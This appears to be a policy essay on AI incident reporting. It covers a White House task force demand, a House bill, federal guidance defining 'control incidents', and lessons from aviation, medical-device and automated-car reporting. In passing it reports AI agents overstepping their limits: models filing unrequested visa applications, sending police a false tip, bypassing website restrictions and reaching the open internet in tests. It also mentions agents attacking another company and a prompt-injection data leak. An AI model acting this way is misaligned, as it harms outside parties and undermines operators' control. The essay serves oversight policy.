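On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that its model had mistakenly filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the company contacted the new force the next day and published its own account that evening. Another of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) adds that Claude had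 worked around websites' restrictions and that Anthropic had since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September, about four months after the first visa application and about two months after the model sent the police tip in July. According to Hoefer, the police criticised the delay. The State Department did not hear about the applications until at least eight days after the discovery. If H.R. 9477 had been in force and had covered them, its seven-day limit would have expired by October 7. The company might have replied that it needed time to work out what it had found.

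The force's leaders answered on October 9 that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this "not optional" and referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies. Curi and colleagues point out that the leaders did not explain how they would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. The leaders also did not say whether "immediately" meant after an incident or after its discovery. In the case of the first visa application, the discovery came four months after the incident.

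They told Anthropic that they expected full transparency to the public as well as to the affected organisations, which is more than H.R. 9477 would require. Anthropic's published account confirmed the Philadelphia incident but gave no details about the other government agencies.

Gold (2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies (*Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force adopted its charter the following week and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

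One day later, NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten practices for companies that train or test powerful AI agents. The practices are voluntary, although the White House had just called reporting compulsory. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

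The guidance is most useful for its definitions. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Under these definitions, the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach were both very likely control incidents, and classifying them does not require estimating how much either raised the risk of catastrophe.

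The definition leaves out agents that follow hidden commands from an attacker, because someone did instruct them. The Copilot data leak caused by malicious emails would therefore count as a cybersecurity incident. A chatbot that gives bad advice is also outside the definition, because it has not broken out of anything.

Hoefer advises companies to respond to a control incident by preserving evidence, keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, finding the root cause and strengthening their controls before restarting. Hoefer also recommends opening a channel for reports from outsiders. OpenAI might have used one in July, when it had lost control of its agents and found out from the company they had attacked.

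Companies may hesitate to report failures to the agencies that wrote the guidance. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the NIST centre that helped to write the guidance had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The same government also buys AI, controls its export and now demands reports about it. Other industries have long known that it matters who receives the reports.

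### A study of nine industries

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine safety-critical industries with well-established reporting in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From earlier research, they derived seven choices that the designers of any reporting system must make, including who reports to whom, whether the law requires reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what the recipient does after receiving a report. They then selected reporting systems from the nine industries and classified them by these choices.

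Designers of a reporting system must first choose whether it should help people learn from failures or hold someone responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to do both, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People describe their mistakes more freely to someone who can't fine them, but a regulator that can't fine anyone has little power to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. Slides from a May 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), similarly distinguish incident reporting from information sharing. In the slides, incident reporting is a formal notice that usually goes one way from industry to an authority, while information sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers and governments.

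Wei and Heim also found that eight of the nine industries don't rely on independent databases alone. But an independent database can get the cooperation that the AI Incident Database lacks. One for dams, for example, draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections.

Several reporting channels can also catch many more incidents than one. A study estimated that 91% of commercial aircraft collisions with birds or other wildlife were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already filed. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, from pilots to airport workers. This is decent evidence for the Georgetown proposal, although a wildlife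 collision is easier to notice than a wrong answer in a private conversation.

Wei and Heim chose industries in which reporting was already robust, so they could describe how established systems work but not how often such systems fail or how many accidents they prevent. They also left out security incidents, which are a large part of what H.R. 9477 would cover. Three American systems, for aviation, medical devices and automated cars, show in more detail what the different designs achieve.

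### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

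The FAA started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year.

A pilot who drifts to the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA an account of what happened. Analysts read it, phone the pilot if they need more detail, remove the names and return the identifying slip. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and publish a monthly newsletter and a searchable database. If the FAA discovers the mistake by other means, it can still record a violation, but it normally waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes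 or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

This arrangement strongly encourages candour, but the reports are incomplete because they come only from people who choose to write them, and NASA warns against using them to calculate how often a problem occurs. Incompleteness matters less for learning, since a single report of a confusing approach chart can be enough to get the chart corrected before there is a crash.

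With language models, it isn't obvious who would fill the pilot's role in a reporting system. A chatbot can't report its own mistake, so the nearest equivalent is probably an engineer who knows that a company fixed a failure without announcing it. But no regulator can suspend an engineer's licence, so waiving that penalty would offer little protection. The engineer has more reason to fear an employer, and would need protection against dismissal.

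Removing names would also work less well in such a small industry. Thousands of crews fly the same type of airliner, but anyone who read about a coding assistant that lost its earlier reasoning after an hour's pause would soon guess it was Claude Code.

### Medical device reports

Makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. They have five working days if they must act to prevent a serious danger to public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year and publishes most of them.

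Even so, the record has large gaps. In 1986 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. At the time, manufacturers had to report problems but hospitals did not. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to today's rate. But it shows how few problems a regulator may learn about when only the manufacturer has to report, as would be the case under H.R. 9477.

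Manufacturers also report late. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million of their reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% had reached the FDA within 30 days, while 9% took more than six months. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time. A legal deadline helps only if the authority checks it, which requires knowing when the company learned of the problem.

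The FDA created a third gap itself by letting some manufacturers, for years, file summaries that it kept out of its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that manufacturers had reported about 1.1 million events this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who looked up staplers in the public database would have been badly misled. After the Kaiser report, the FDA ended the programme and released the old data.

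Surgeons learned nothing from reports that only the regulator could read, and H.R. 9477 would likewise restrict every report to the regulator. The device reports are also poor evidence of causes. Many are only a few lines long, and the FDA warns that a report does not prove that the device caused the harm.

A faulty chatbot would be harder to examine than a faulty stapler. A hospital can keep the stapler, which has a model number, for an investigator. A chatbot's user has only a transcript, and the vendor may already have replaced the version that produced it. A similar scheme for chatbots would have to require vendors to preserve the version involved, which none of the three bills clearly does.

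### Crashes of automated cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For serious crashes, companies had to send a first report within one day of learning of the crash and an update after ten days. In 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for the first report to five days.

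The trigger requires a company to decide only whether its software was on, not whether the software was to blame, a question that causes much trouble under the AI laws. In the first ten months, companies filed 392 reports about driver-assistance systems and 130 about cars designed to drive themselves, far more than journalists could have found.

Tesla submitted 273 of the 392 crash reports. The company had many cars on the road, and they sent it data automatically after a crash, while other manufacturers often had to wait for a customer to complain. For these reasons, the count does not show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, and NHTSA warned readers not to compare companies. If Congress made AI developers report failures, those with the best monitoring would probably look worst at first.

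A company can also file a report under the order and still hide the most important part. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging. NHTSA found out, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million. Officials could catch the omission because there was video and an injured woman. If an AI company left the worst part out of a report about its own test environment, there might be no outside witness to reveal it.

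Companies could mark the software version and the description of the crash as confidential in their reports, and Tesla routinely did so, which left readers with little more than a date and a place. But the reports can lead to a public recall filing, which is more informative. US law treats a dangerous software fault in a car as a safety defect, so the company has to file a recall even if it has already fixed the fault remotely.

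In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because their software misjudged how the truck would move while being towed at an odd angle. Waymo updated its whole fleet by January 12, 2024, and filed a recall of 444 vehicles in February, even though the fix was already in place and no owner had to do anything. In much the same circumstances, Microsoft declined to issue a CVE for a flaw in the Copilot audit log.

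A duty to announce repairs of serious faults would work fairly well for chatbots. A reporting duty triggered by an event such as a car crash would not, because a wrong answer causes no comparable event. Someone who files a tax return late because of a chatbot's answer may discover the mistake months later, and the vendor may never learn of it. Such a duty would suit agents better, because establishing that an agent was running when someone entered another organisation's computers without permission is nearly as easy as establishing that driving software was on when a car crashed.

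### Cost, volume and honest reporters

As with California's law, finding incidents would cost more than describing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during testing. It notes that legal duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and says the account of the search shows "how expensive knowing is".

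H.R. 9477 would therefore share a weakness of California's law, since a developer that didn't look for incidents would have none to report. That is a reason to add a minimum standard for monitoring. A company that lets powerful agents operate computers should monitor them anyway. Only designated developers would have to pay for meeting the standard, and a voluntary reporting channel would cost everyone else little.

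Too many reports would be a problem, but other agencies already handle large volumes. The FDA receives two million device reports a year, or about 5,500 a day. It copes partly by using standard codes, and it lets makers of many devices combine routine malfunctions in quarterly summaries, which are public, unlike the earlier ones. NASA's staff screen every report but fully analyse only some. Warner's proposal to give each event a single number would help with duplicates. H.R. 9477 would need a clearer rule on reporting capabilities, or developers might send a new report each time a model did better on a hacking test.

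A system open to the public could receive far more complaints. Matias and Zhang write that developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, quickly reached more than four million users. Officials could not investigate every complaint, but they could search for patterns that a vendor might have missed or prefer not to mention, such as a sudden rise in one kind of error after an update.

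The last objection is that companies could be punished for reporting honestly. McGregor's fear that a frank report will become evidence in court is reasonable, and H.R. 9477 addresses it. But the bill's protection is much broader than what pilots get under NASA's system, which gives no immunity for accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Under H.R. 9477, a company could report a disaster it had knowingly risked, and no court could see the report. Plaintiffs could still use the company's logs, but they might not know which logs to ask for, because the report that mentioned them would be secret.

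Congress could protect people and organizations that report incidents while still informing the public, as it has for medical devices and aviation. US law bars plaintiffs from using a hospital's report about a medical device in a private lawsuit unless the hospital knew the report was false, but the FDA can publish the report without the hospital's name. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings on air crashes, but the parties to a damages suit can't use them as evidence. A federal AI law could likewise provide for a short public account of each incident, bar courts from admitting it as evidence, and penalize the omission of important facts, as in Cruise's case.
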